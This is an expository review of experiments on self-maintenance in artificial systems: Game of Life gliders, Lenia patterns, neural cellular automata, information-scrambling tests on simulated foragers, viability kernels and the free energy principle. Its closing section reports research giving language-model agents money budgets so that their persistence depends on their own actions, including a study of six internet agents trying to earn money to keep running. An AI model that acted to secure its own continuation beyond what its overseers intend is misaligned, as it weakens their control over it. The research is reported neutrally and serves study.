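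In 2020, Beer showed that this network is enough to derive which disturbances a glider survives and what each does to it. The results match those of the exhaustive 2014 trial. This partly answers the complaint that autopoiesis yields few hypotheses, since a description of the glider's organisation predicts exactly what will destroy it. Gaul has since extended the theory to a broader class of automata called Larger than Life. It is less clear how to extend it to continuous automata, let alone to cells, where nobody could write out the whole network.

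A moving glider also enters cells whose next state depends on a further ring of surroundings. When Beer and colleagues included that ring, they had 78 cells and $2^{78}$ possible arrangements. Among the arrangements with a glider at the centre, about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ still contain one after the next step and about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ do not, so the glider survives in roughly one in 790. Because a glider cannot detect the outer ring, two gliders with identical immediate surroundings may behave identically until one is destroyed, with no chance to prepare.

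These counts depend on what an observer regards as destruction. Beer and colleagues treat a glider as gone if its organisation is disrupted to any degree. They note that someone could instead say it had survived if it re-formed immediately, and that this would move the line between life and death. By the strict standard, a block with a missing corner is already dead, and the block that appears in its place one step later is a new one. A recovery test needs the looser standard, because a system can recover only if it still exists while disrupted.

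Beer has also studied gliders over longer periods. *Bittorio revisited* (2019) works out the possible histories of a glider in very small grids, where the glider and its surroundings change each other. *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020) follows the density of gliders from random starts and explains it by how often they form, persist and break up. Someone who only counted gliders at intervals could mistake a steady supply of new ones for the survival of old ones.

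### What can be at risk

In their 2023 paper on precariousness, Beer and Di Paolo used the glider to separate three kinds of fragility.

- Systemic fragility means that the system as a whole can cease to exist, as a glider does when a collision leaves only blinkers. This is possible only if the system is made of something that can go on without it.
- Processual fragility means that the processes making up the system depend on one another and stop if the others do. A glider's next live cell appears only because earlier processes left three live neighbours in the right places.
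- Thermodynamic fragility means that the system needs a continuing supply of energy or matter to hold off decay.

The standard Game of Life has nothing that corresponds to energy. Creating or maintaining a live cell uses up no resource, so a glider has the first two kinds of fragility but not the third, thermodynamic fragility. To make gliders thermodynamically fragile, a programmer would have to add a rule under which live cells use up a resource.

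Beer and Di Paolo trace each kind of fragility to which parts of a model are built in and which have to emerge. Whatever is built into the rules cannot be at risk. A collision can scatter a glider, but the cells of the grid never wear out, and the rule that makes a dead cell live when it has three live neighbours never fails. Likewise, no reaction in the 1974 simulated cell destroyed the catalyst.

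Many simulated animals have a permanent body and an energy level, and their programmer declares them dead when the level reaches zero. Beer and colleagues call this an extrinsic viability constraint because it is imposed from outside, whereas the glider's limits are intrinsic because they follow from how it is put together. Since an animal with a permanent body can run out of energy but cannot fall apart, an experiment on it may show that it keeps itself supplied with energy, but cannot show that it maintains its body.

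The distinction between thermodynamic and systemic fragility also helps with Hinrichs and colleagues' objection that an operator can pause a simulation without damaging the patterns in it. The objection is a good argument against calling a glider thermodynamically fragile, because a paused glider doesn't decay as a living cell does when its activity stops. It is a weak argument against calling a glider systemically fragile, because a glider on course to hit a block will still hit it after the operator restarts the program.

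### Lenia and the obstacle course

Bert Chan's Lenia is a family of continuous automata descended from Life. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, a cell takes a weighted sum of the values around it, converts that sum into an amount of growth or shrinkage, and adds this to its own value. Lenia supports smooth, moving patterns that look like microscopic animals, but most are delicate. According to *Continuous Game of Life* (2026), when Lenia's gliders interact with something, they readily vanish or explode into a pattern that fills the space.

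In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) searched for tougher moving patterns. They used two channels, or grids laid over each other. One held the pattern, whose behaviour depended on ten rules with 132 adjustable numbers. The other held the obstacles, and a rule written by hand sharply lowered the value of any pattern cell under an obstacle. The pattern had no sensors, so it could respond to an obstacle only through the deformation the obstacle caused, which Hamon and colleagues compare to touch.

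The search program chose both the 132 numbers and the starting pattern, a patch of 40 by 40 cells. Each run began by trying 40 random choices and recording where the resulting pattern ended up after 50 steps. In each of the next 120 rounds, the program picked a target position, usually a little beyond those already reached, and took the stored choice that had come closest to it. It then improved that choice by gradient descent, which means calculating how a small change in each number would affect the error and adjusting all the numbers to reduce it. The error was the difference between the final state and a disk drawn at the target, so it was large if the pattern missed the target, vanished or spread out.

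The program kept patterns that reached many different positions, rather than only refining the best one. Hamon and colleagues call this diversity search, and it supplied starting points for harder targets. The grid's layout created a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks. The left half was empty, and the right half contained eight round obstacles in random places. Patterns first had to move at all, then move further, and then get through the obstacles.

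Hamon and colleagues say that a system has sensorimotor agency if it forms its own body, maintains its individuality and behaves functionally in its environment. They turned this into three tests. A pattern must remain a single compact object for a long time without vanishing or exploding. It must travel a minimum distance, which excludes patterns that avoid obstacles by sitting still. It must also survive at least 95% of 50 runs on an obstacle course. Each run lasts 2,000 steps, forty times as long as in training, and has 24 obstacles, one of them directly in the pattern's path.

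They compared ten runs of their search with random choices of the same parameters, at the same cost in simulations.

| | Curriculum search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | About 117,000 | About 117,000 |
| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Those that survived at least 95% of obstacle runs | 261 | 20 |

Nine of the ten runs produced at least one pattern that passed all three tests. The search found thirteen times as many such patterns as random choice did, and they were generally faster. But only 54% of the search's moving patterns passed the obstacle test, compared with 67% of those found by random choice. This comparison is slightly biased against the search because its 486 patterns include early ones that were not trained with obstacles. When Hamon and colleagues left obstacles out of training, the patterns were less robust, so training with obstacles did contribute.

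### Disturbances outside the training

Hamon and colleagues then tested the ten best patterns against nine kinds of disturbance, each at five strengths, with ten runs per combination. The patterns almost always survived with up to 48 obstacles, but fast-moving obstacles were much more dangerous. They always survived when only a random selection of cells updated at each step, although in training every cell had updated together. They tolerated considerable random noise in the cell values but disintegrated when there was more. Most also worked when enlarged or shrunk, though some died at 15% of the original size.

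In less formal trials, Hamon and colleagues erased part of a pattern by hand, and it rebuilt its shape and changed direction. They also put several copies in one grid, although the search had trained each pattern alone. Many copies stayed separate rather than merging, which would pass McMullin's collision test. Some pairs travelled together, separated briefly at an obstacle and then rejoined. Occasionally a collision produced a third pattern that moved through obstacles like the other two.

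The range of disturbances is impressive, but the scores measure only whether a pattern is intact at the end. Hamon and colleagues' glossary defines self-maintenance more strictly, as a structure's ability to modify its interactions with its environment so as to maintain its integrity. A pattern could stay intact without modifying any interaction, as a rock does in a stream. The change of direction after an erasure is better evidence of self-maintenance, because moving away from whatever caused the damage should prevent more of it. But Hamon and colleagues observed this in selected patterns and did not measure how much turning adds to survival.

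They also suggest that the final shape is a strong attractor, a state that many different starting states converge to. The bottom of a bowl is also an attractor for a ball, but a moving Lenia pattern has to keep growing at the front and dissolving at the back at matched rates. It explodes if growth outpaces dissolution and vanishes if growth falls behind. However, the pattern doesn't need supplies. Hamon and colleagues propose adding food, conservation of mass and a need for memory, so that patterns might have to compete, forage or anticipate.

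### Neural cellular automata

A few years earlier, Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues had trained a different kind of automaton to repair itself. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), every cell runs a copy of the same small neural network, which takes the states of the cell and its neighbours as input and outputs a change to the cell's state. The researchers used gradient descent to adjust the network until a single cell grew into a chosen picture, such as a lizard.

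When networks were trained only to grow the picture, the lizard often appeared on schedule but then decayed or kept growing. The researchers therefore used finished lizards as starting states for later rounds of training, which rewarded networks that kept the picture stable. When they cut pieces out of these lizards, some partly grew back, although the training had not involved cutting. Others failed to recover or grew out of control. Regrowth became far more reliable once the researchers damaged some of the lizards during training.

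Cells in these automata update at random moments, which constantly introduces errors into the picture, and a network that holds the picture steady must correct them. A missing leg is a much larger error of a similar kind, which helps explain why a network can partly regrow one without having been trained on damage. Training on damage extends the correction to errors that ordinary drift would never produce.

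Hamon and colleagues' patterns go further because they move, and because their training specified only a place to reach and a rough disk, not a detailed picture to restore. Training partly prepared them to regrow after an erasure, since an obstacle wipes out whatever part of the pattern it covers, which is nearly the same as erasing a patch by hand. The changes of size, irregular updates and meetings with other patterns were less like anything in training, so the patterns' ability to handle them is better evidence of a general ability.

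### Who draws the boundary

These experiments require someone to specify which cells belong to the pattern, because Life's rules treat every cell alike and don't mark a boundary like a lizard's skin. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* points out that asking what an agent would do in a different context is therefore meaningless until someone defines an operation for placing the agent there.

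Beer includes a ring of dead cells in the glider because they take part in the processes that keep it going. Another observer might count only the five live cells. That observer would treat a live cell in the ring as an outside disturbance, whereas Beer would say there was no glider to begin with. The two would test different sets of disturbances and get different percentages from the same grid.

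According to the research website LocalCharts, the naive solution of treating the glider and the rest of the grid as two automata that exchange signals does not work. The difficulty is that after four steps the glider has moved, and some cells that belonged to it now belong to the background.

Theories of regulation tend to assume that someone has already separated the regulator from its world. Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) models the two as machines that interact through shared tapes. To apply this model to a glider in the Game of Life, someone first has to decide which cells make up the regulator. According to *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026), Ruffini has also studied persistence, regulation and the disappearance of organised patterns in the Game of Life.

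LuValle and colleagues treat the boundary as an experimental condition that should be reported, like the temperature of a water bath. They suggest that future work should check whether a result holds for every plausible boundary. The claim that most crowded surroundings destroy a glider would probably pass this check, but the figure of 99.57% would not.

### Restricting action when every cell obeys one rule

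An experimenter can test a bacterium by stopping its flagella and leaving the rest of the organism alone. A glider has no separate part that moves it. Its cells follow the same rule as every other cell in the grid, so switching off the rule for the glider means suspending the automaton's laws in one place.

If the experimenter stops the glider's activity by freezing the 3×3 square in the diagram and lets the rest of the grid run, the glider lasts indefinitely, but its surroundings start to fill with debris. A live cell appears below D at the next step, because it has C, D and E as neighbours, and two more appear beside that cell a step later.

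An experimenter could let a pattern run but stop it from affecting anything else. LuValle and colleagues did something like this in one-dimensional automata. They flipped a cell inside a chosen region, let the region develop, and at every step reset all the cells outside it to the states they would have had without the flip. This showed whether the effects of the flip could last inside the region without passing through its surroundings. They warn that lasting effects are not a sign of self-maintenance, since a mechanism that repaired damage would erase them.

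A cruder version for the glider keeps every cell outside the 3×3 square dead. The cell below D must come alive at the next step for the glider to continue, but the restriction prevents it. After two steps, three cells remain in the corner of the square. After three steps, they form a block, which the same treatment leaves unchanged.

Restriction therefore degrades the glider but not the block, so the glider looks like the self-maintaining system here, which it did not in the recovery test. This does not show that the glider moves in order to survive, because Beer's definition requires a glider to shift by one cell every four steps, so anything confined to one place cannot be a glider. An experimenter can hold an oil droplet still and time its reaction, but a confined glider has no further process to time.

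For Lenia, a passive stand-in would be more informative than confinement. The experimenter could record a pattern's path, then move a still picture of the pattern along the same path and delete any part that an obstacle covers. The picture would serve as a passive control, like the copper lizard. If each of 20 obstacles deleted 5% of what was left, about 36% of the picture would remain. A live pattern that arrived whole would have regrown what the picture lost. To find out what turning contributes, the experimenter could also move the picture through the obstacles in a straight line and compare how much was deleted on each path.

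### Whose robustness is it?

Even regrowth measured in this way may result more from the rules than from the pattern. Hamon and colleagues' search adjusted the rules of the pattern's whole channel along with the starting pattern, as if someone had tuned the laws of chemistry until a particular kind of cell survived. Evolution, by contrast, produced the link between warmth and oxygen loss in *E. coli* by changing the bacteria, while the chemistry around them stayed the same.

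They also tested other starting patterns. A plain disk of about the right size, shaded so that one side differed from the other, developed into the same moving pattern as the optimised patch. A very large disk broke up into several of these patterns, and small or symmetrical disks often died out. Under these rules, a lump of matter can therefore turn into the pattern even if it was never the pattern before. When a pattern recovers after an obstacle removes part of it, the remainder may just be another lump that the rules turn into the pattern.

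A defender of the pattern could reply that real cells also depend heavily on spontaneous chemistry. Oleate vesicles form by themselves, and a cell relies on the same tendency when its membrane closes over a small hole. Robustness can also arise without training. Hamon and colleagues' random search found 20 patterns that passed the obstacle test, although it took 117,000 attempts and a filter.

Repair depends on both the rule and the state of the pattern. An experimenter can separate the two contributions by keeping the rule fixed and comparing patterns. For example, the same rule restores a block's missing corner but turns a damaged glider into something else, so the difference must lie in how the cells are arranged. Even so, the block's recovery is not self-maintenance, because its arrangement does nothing to prevent or oppose a disturbance from outside.

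A more demanding comparison would put a robust pattern and a fragile one in the same grid. Flow Lenia, a later version of Lenia in which the total mass stays constant, allows several species to coexist and compete for matter. It can also attach the rule's parameters to the matter, so that each species carries its own version of the rule. Each pattern would then carry part of what repairs it, and could lose that part to its neighbours if it broke up.

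## Simulated foragers deprived of information

Animals have to find food, unlike Hamon and colleagues' patterns, which need none. An experimenter can take away an animal's information about where the food is while leaving its body, its movement and the food unchanged. If the animal then dies sooner, the information was helping to keep it alive.

### Swapping the surroundings

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turned this idea into a test for any physical system. They illustrate it with a rock, a hurricane and a bird that hides food. If an experimenter moved many rocks to different fields, about as many would crumble to dust within a year as if they had stayed where they were. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air would be about as strong an hour later as if they had not been moved.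 But a bird moved to an unfamiliar forest could not find the food it hid, so it would be more likely to die within the year.

The hurricane is the most informative of these cases. Like a candle flame, it is far from equilibrium and would die out if sealed off from its energy supply, so the isolation test groups it with the bird. Swapping its surroundings instead groups it with the rock, because although a hurricane needs warm water, its survival hardly depends on any match between its own state and the details of the ocean beneath it.

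Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this procedure scrambling. Let $X_0$ be the state of the system at the start and $Y_0$ the state of its surroundings. The two have a joint distribution $p(x_0, y_0)$, which records which memories go with which forests. Scrambling replaces it with

$p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$

Every memory and every forest is now as common as before, but they no longer go together. The experimenter lets both versions run for a time $\tau$ and compares the system's viability, $V$:

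$\Delta V = V_{actual}(\tau) - V_{scrambled}(\tau)$

This difference is the viability value of information. For $V$, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's later state:

$V = -S(X_\tau) = \sum p(x_\tau) \log_2 p(x_\tau)$

Entropy measures how widely the possible states are spread. $V$ is zero if the system is certain to be in one particular state, and it falls as more states become possible. They chose entropy partly because very few of a system's possible states are living ones, so a system whose later state could be almost anything is almost certainly dead. By one estimate they cite, there are about $2^{46,000,000}$ possible arrangements of an *E. coli* cell's atoms for every arrangement that makes a living cell.

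Survival probability is easier to work with. Suppose food lies an hour's walk to the left or to the right, with equal probability, and a forager has enough reserves to walk for two hours. If it goes the wrong way, it starves before it can reach the other side. Scrambling the forager's information about where the food is therefore lowers its survival probability from 1 to 1/2.

| System | Survival, information intact | Survival, scrambled | Value of information |
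|---|---|---|---|
| Forager that goes towards the food | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forager with reserves for both sides | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forager that goes away from the food | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rock | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scrambled forager walks for as long and as fast as before, so scrambling removes only its aim. Vickers and Schwarzkopf's randomly wandering skink served the same purpose. Preventing the forager from walking would have a larger effect, since it would always starve.

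Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare the forager that goes the wrong way to a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. The forager's information has negative value because the forager would live longer without it.

### How much of the information matters

Complete scrambling shows that some of the information matters, but not how much. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a system with one bit of information about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival. To separate the two, the experimenter scrambles only some of the information, by merging states of the surroundings so that the system can no longer distinguish them. Semantic information is the smallest amount that can remain while viability stays at its original level, which in this example is one bit.

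In a simulation from the same paper, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent has exact information about the food's location, which amounts to $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. It eats the food once the two are within one place of each other. Food in the second, third or fourth place is therefore within reach from the start, and the agent loses nothing if it can't tell these places apart. It only needs to distinguish far left, near and far right, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. That takes 1.37 bits, so about 60% of the agent's information is semantic.

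Such information can provide far more energy than it takes to acquire. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger that contains a million joules of energy and is in one of two places. A system that can visit only one place, and lacks the bit that identifies the right one, misses half a million joules on average. The thermodynamic minimum for acquiring a bit at room temperature is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, although a real animal would use much more energy to look.

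They also suggest that a system might count as an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. They leave open which of their measures would be best, but the choice matters because the amount of semantic information includes every bit that affects viability, whether it helps or harms. By that measure, the forager that always walks away from its food would have one bit, the same as the forager that finds it.

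### A forager with a noisy sensor

*Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) contains the first detailed application to a model organism. Its forager moves at constant speed across a square plain, burning fuel, and dies when its tank is empty. Food items appear at random places and decay after a while. Each holds a tenth of a tank. The forager collects any food within 1 unit and can sense food up to 4 units away. When it senses an item, it turns towards it and travels in a straight line until it collects something.

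Sowinski and colleagues removed information by making the forager turn in slightly the wrong direction. A noise setting, $\eta$, determined the largest possible error. The error was equally likely to be anything from $-180\eta$ to $+180\eta$ degrees, so $\eta = 0$ meant perfect aim and $\eta = 1$ meant a random direction. The information that the forager gained from each sighting was

$T = \log_2(1/\eta)$

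For each of 200 noise settings, they started 10,000 foragers with half a tank of fuel and measured how long they lived.

Small errors made very little difference. As the noise increased, expected lifetime stayed on a plateau until a threshold, and then fell steeply. The position of the threshold follows from geometry. The forager does not have to hit the food exactly, because it collects anything within 1 unit of its path. For an item at the edge of its sensing range, it can therefore afford to be wrong by an angle whose sine is $1/4$, which is about 14.5 degrees. In general, the critical noise is

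$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\sin^{-1}\frac{r}{R}$

where $r$ is the collecting distance and $R$ the sensing distance. With $r = 1$ and $R = 4$, it is about 0.08, which corresponds to 3.6 bits per sighting.

| Largest error | Information per sighting | Chance that the path passes within reach of food sensed at 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6° | 5.6 bits | 100% |
| 14.5° | 3.6 bits | 100% |
| 45° | 2 bits | 32% |
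| 180° | 0 bits | 8% |

The plateau slopes slightly, because a forager that approaches food off-centre has to travel a little further to reach it. With these distances, Sowinski and colleagues' formula puts the loss of lifetime at the threshold at no more than about 4%. The loss beyond the threshold is much larger. Runs on the plateau averaged about 750 time steps, roughly 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. For a forager that turns at random, they derive an expected lifetime of

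$V(0) = \frac{s_0/\mu}{1 - v/v_{max}}$

where $s_0$ is its starting fuel, $\mu$ the rate at which it burns fuel, $v$ its speed, and $v_{max}$ the speed at which it would run into enough food by accident to live indefinitely. At the speed they used for their main results, which was 40% of $v_{max}$, this comes to about 0.83 of the time a full tank lasts. With no food at all, the forager would last 0.5.

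The threshold stayed in the same place at six different speeds, and when the foragers wandered randomly between sightings or varied their speed. Using the median lifetime instead of the mean didn't move it either. These changes did affect the height of the plateau. A slow forager has a shorter lifetime than a fast one even with perfect aim, but both lifetimes start to fall at the same level of noise.

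The 3.6-bit figure, however, applies to one rather inflexible design. The forager doesn't look again after picking a direction, and if it misses its target, it keeps going until it bumps into something else. An animal that checked its course halfway could manage with a much cruder sensor. The formula also implies that a longer-range sensor can require more information. If the forager could sense food at 8 units instead of 4, the threshold would rise to about 4.6 bits per sighting, because it would set off towards more distant targets, which are harder to hit.

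The experiment is still a good example of a controlled test. At every noise setting, the forager has the same fuel, speed and food supply, and it turns whenever it senses something. Only the relation between its direction and the food changes. But like other simulated animals with a permanent body, the forager can only run out of fuel, so the results do not show that it maintains its body.

### What the value depends on

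Negative entropy can be a misleading measure of viability when an experimenter scrambles a forager's information. Suppose the experimenter records only whether the forager from the first table is alive or dead. The informed forager is certain to be alive, so its entropy is zero. Scrambling its information gives it an even chance of being alive or dead, which raises the entropy to one bit, so the information is valued at one bit. But the forager that always walks away from food is certain to be dead, so its entropy is also zero, and its information is also valued at one bit even though that information is fatal.

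The problem disappears if the record includes the many states a dead forager can be in. If a living forager has one possible state and a dead one has 1,024 equally likely states, the informed forager's information is worth 6 bits and the other forager's is worth −4. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulated agent therefore enters a high-entropy state when it dies. They acknowledge the measure's underlying weakness, that a system can have low entropy in a state where it could not maintain itself. A rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so the measure would not register a change from one to the other.

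Distance from thermodynamic equilibrium is another possible measure, but it is difficult to define for an open system between a hot and a cold reservoir, because there is no equilibrium to measure from. Survival probability avoids this problem but requires specifying which states count as alive, which is easy for a program with a fuel tank and extremely hard for a bacterium.

The time span matters as much as the measure. Suppose one meal sustains the simple forager for a day and no more food follows.

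| Time of measurement | Informed forager alive | Scrambled forager alive | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 12 hours | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 3 days | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that for humans the useful range of timescales runs from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years. Sowinski and colleagues used expected lifetime, which adds up survival over all moments, so they didn't have to choose a single one. But expected lifetime doesn't show when the information helped, so a reflex that prevents early deaths could get the same score as a memory that prevents later ones.

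The result also depends on where the boundary between the system and its surroundings is drawn, as it did for gliders. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. If the device counts as part of the surroundings, the information that keeps the person alive flows from the person to the device, and scrambling what the person senses would not reveal it.

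Information may also be in the body before the experiment starts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish stored information, such as the bird's memory of its hiding places, from observed information, which a system gains over time, as a bacterium does in a gradient. Each needs its own intervention, because scrambling one can leave the other intact. A bird with scrambled vision may still fly to the right tree from memory, so an experimenter who scrambled only current sensing could wrongly conclude that information is worthless to an animal that relies on what it learned last autumn.

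Inherited information is even easier to overlook. Suppose a species of forager lives where the food is always on the left, and every member turns left from birth. Swapping individuals between places changes nothing because all the places are alike, so the value of information is zero even though the foragers are perfectly suited to their surroundings. To detect the inherited information, the experimenter needs a second population that turns right and lives where food is on the right. Swapping the two populations would kill both. Ecologists run a similar test when they move plants between two habitats to see whether each population is adapted to its own.

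### The same information, used well or badly

In a 2026 preprint, LuValle and colleagues built two simple controllers to show that the amount of information does not determine its usefulness. In each round, a fair coin toss sets a challenge, and the controller must produce the matching response. The signal passes through a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, an internal channel that is wrong 5% of the time, and an actuator that is wrong 10% of the time. One controller passes the signal on unchanged, and the other reverses it.

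The information that passes through a link with error rate $e$ is

$1 - h(e), \quad h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$

This gives 0.53 bits for the sensor, 0.71 for the internal channel and 0.53 for the actuator. The figures are the same for both controllers because reversing a signal loses no information. However, the first controller succeeds in 78.8% of rounds, and the second, which reverses the signal, succeeds in 21.2%. A third controller, which ignores its sensor and responds at random, succeeds half the time. The reversing controller would therefore do better if it were cut off from its sensor, like the forager that walks away from food.

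This undermines any attempt to recognise self-maintenance from the amount of information exchanged. The value of information can still distinguish the two controllers, because it compares outcomes and would be positive for one and negative for the other. LuValle and colleagues do prove, however, that a controller needs a minimum amount of information to fail less than half the time. If it fails with a probability $\varepsilon$ below one half, every link in the chain must carry at least $1 - h(\varepsilon)$ bits, which is about 0.25 bits for a failure rate of 21.2%. The proof assumes that the challenge is unpredictable, that no single response works for every challenge, and that the signal has no other route to the outcome. It does not cover a seed that survives winter inside a hard coat, because the same coat works in every kind of winter.

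One of the cellular automata tested shows why a lasting disturbance is not a sign of self-maintenance. Under its rule, every cell keeps its current state forever, so a flipped cell stays flipped. In a region ten cells wide, this rule scored 0.1 for retention because one cell in ten stayed flipped.

LuValle and colleagues propose testing living things by comparing their survival when a channel of information is intact and when it is disrupted. This is essentially Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test with two added precautions. The disrupted channel should still deliver the same overall mix of signals, and the disruption should not injure the organism or deprive it of materials. LuValle and colleagues did not carry out such an experiment.

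### An agent that cannot repair itself

Scrambling removes a system's information but leaves its actions intact. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, instead removed an action from a simulated agent that could respond to its exact state. The agent occupies a position on a ring and can move left, move right or repair itself. Each action requires some of a resource, and the agent can take only those it has enough for. Noise sometimes damages the agent.

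Tsiokos counted the states from which the agent could survive indefinitely. Mathematicians call the set of these states the viability kernel. A state belongs to the kernel if the agent has the resources to take at least one action whose possible outcomes are all in the kernel too. To find the kernel, a program starts with the set of all safe states, removes those where no action the agent can take is certain to keep it in the set, and repeats this until there are no more to remove.

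In a smaller, invented example, a machine holds one or two units of fuel and is either intact or damaged, so it has four possible states. It stops for good if it runs out of fuel. While intact, it can gather one unit per step, up to its limit of two, but gathering may damage it. While damaged, it gathers nothing and burns one unit per step. Repair takes one step, uses one unit and always works.

If the machine is damaged with one unit left, it will stop whatever it does. It can keep going from the other three states, which form the kernel, because with two units it always has enough to repair itself and then gather again. Without the ability to repair, a machine damaged with two units ends up damaged with one, so that state drops out of the kernel. Both intact states then drop out too, since gathering may lead to damage, and the kernel is left empty.

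In Tsiokos's simulation, the kernel contained 64 states when repair was available and none when he removed repair but kept the costs of acting. It still contained 64 states when he made repair unreliable or increased the noise.

In this comparison, a state counted as safe if the agent's budget was at least one unit, whether or not the agent was damaged. Removing repair must therefore have emptied the kernel by affecting the agent's budget, but Tsiokos does not trace how. In a separate experiment, he also counted damaged states as unsafe. The kernel then ranged from 56 states to none as he varied the noise and the amount of budget that repair used.

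The definition also does not account for probability, so an outcome that happens once in a million steps removes a state from the kernel just as one that happens every other step does. Tsiokos calls this conservative, which is fair for a small simulation, but by this standard every animal has an empty kernel, since no action removes all possibility of death. Survival over a stated period would be more useful outside a simulation. The kernel also covers only what the agent could do, so an agent with 64 states in its kernel might still choose badly and die.

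Tsiokos includes a useful check on whether an agent is acting at all. In one toy system, an outside schedule determines what happens next, and the agent's actions have no effect. The agent appears to have one bit of control over its surroundings if the modeller mistakenly treats the schedule as the agent's choice, but zero bits if the modeller treats it as part of the surroundings.

The scrambling test can miss active self-maintenance, as the small machine above shows. Starting intact with one unit of fuel, the machine could survive by gathering and repairing on alternate steps, without ever checking for damage. Scrambling its information about its condition or surroundings would not affect its survival, so the test would give a value of zero, as for the rock. Yet the machine would stop soon after an experimenter disabled its repairs. A positive value of information is still good evidence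 that a system uses information to keep itself going, but a value of zero does not show that the system is passive.

### Pendulums, governors and people

The free energy principle, an influential theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes self-maintenance in terms of information without any such test. It holds that anything that persists while remaining distinct from its surroundings can be described as if it were predicting its sensory states and acting to make the predictions come true. More precisely, such a system behaves as if it were minimising variational free energy, which is never smaller than surprise. The surprise of a state is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of that state for the kind of system in question, so it is high for a fish out of water.

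Critics object that this describes pendulums as well as people. The passive system from the cursor experiments shows why. With random disturbances, it follows

$x' = -kx + \text{noise}$

Over time, $x$ takes on a bell-shaped distribution around zero with some variance $\sigma^2$. The surprise of being at $x$ is then $x^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and its slope is $x/\sigma^2$. The pull back towards zero, $-kx$, equals $-k\sigma^2$ times that slope. So the system always tends to move in the direction that reduces surprise. This description is another way of writing the equation for a ball in a bowl with a lot of friction, so the fact that a system fits it cannot be evidence that the system does anything to maintain itself.

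In *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder* (2020), Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg made the objection using the Watt governor, a machine that does regulate something. It controls the speed of a steam engine with two weighted arms on a spinning shaft. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve. Philosophers have used the governor as an example of control without internal representation, but Baltieri and colleagues derived equations in which it has a model of the engine and acts to reduce its prediction errors. They concluded that such a model may be only an observer's description, and that a theory that fits virtually any system may explain little about cognition. They still regard the mathematics as useful for building models.

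Friston replies to this kind of criticism that the free energy principle is meant to apply to everything. He compares it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action, which nobody tries to refute by experiment. Physicists use Hamilton's principle to derive equations for particular systems, then test those equations. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the free energy principle alone cannot distinguish active self-maintenance from passive stability.

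Other defenders have tried to add the missing distinction. In *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, including Friston, discuss two pendulum clocks that fall into step because they hang from the same beam. They call this mere active inference, since each pendulum responds only to what is happening now. They argue that organisms have models with temporal depth, which cover the consequences of actions they have not yet taken, and they call this adaptive active inference.

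To test that distinction, an experimenter would need to show that the system acts on an advance cue and that a false cue misleads it. Writing down a model that fits the system is not enough. Baltieri and colleagues' analysis shows how easily an observer can attribute a model to a machine, and there is no obvious reason why a model with temporal depth would be harder to attribute.

Scrambling separates these cases more easily. Each clock would keep ticking if it were hung beside a different partner. If a governor's arms responded to the speed of another engine, its own engine would race or stall, but the governor would be undamaged. A person who received someone else's sensations would soon collide with something. The result for the governor, however, depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the governor and its engine count as one system, and the engine can race until it flies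 apart, the information does help keep that system in existence.

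## Language-model agents that can run out of resources

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of human writing, that produces text in reply to text. Unlike the simulated forager in the last section, which starves if it fails to find food, a language model normally keeps running whether its replies are good or bad. Researchers turn it into an agent by adding software that runs it repeatedly, stores its notes between runs, and lets it use tools such as email and web browsers. The agent can then act for weeks, but it usually keeps running only because somebody else pays for the computing.

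Some researchers give agents a budget of money or simulated energy. Actions use it up, and the agent ends when none is left. Its persistence then depends partly on what it does, so an experimenter can test whether its actions help it persist. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) give another reason for building such agents in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They argue that agents that can suffer damage and die would have to learn how their surroundings really work, and might come to protect others they depend on. In most reinforcement learning (training by reward), the program resets the agent and its surroundings when an episode ends, so an agent that dies just starts again. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal only if it can reach a state that it cannot leave by any action and from which nobody resets it.

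### OpenLife

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. The agents ran on several companies' models and had no assigned task. Each agent had a long-term memory and files describing who it was and how it should act. It could rewrite these files, and the software fed them back to it whenever it woke. Every call to the language model reduced the agent's balance, and the researchers treated an empty balance as death.

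The starting balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to sustain itself before the money ran out. On 9 May, Masumori and colleagues began paying an allowance of $15 a day to keep the agents running. The only income they report came in mid-June, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent called sami had written and published. That equals eight hours of the allowance. Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the agents' weakness at sustained, self-directed work and partly to the internet, where signing up for services can require a phone number and proof that the user is human.

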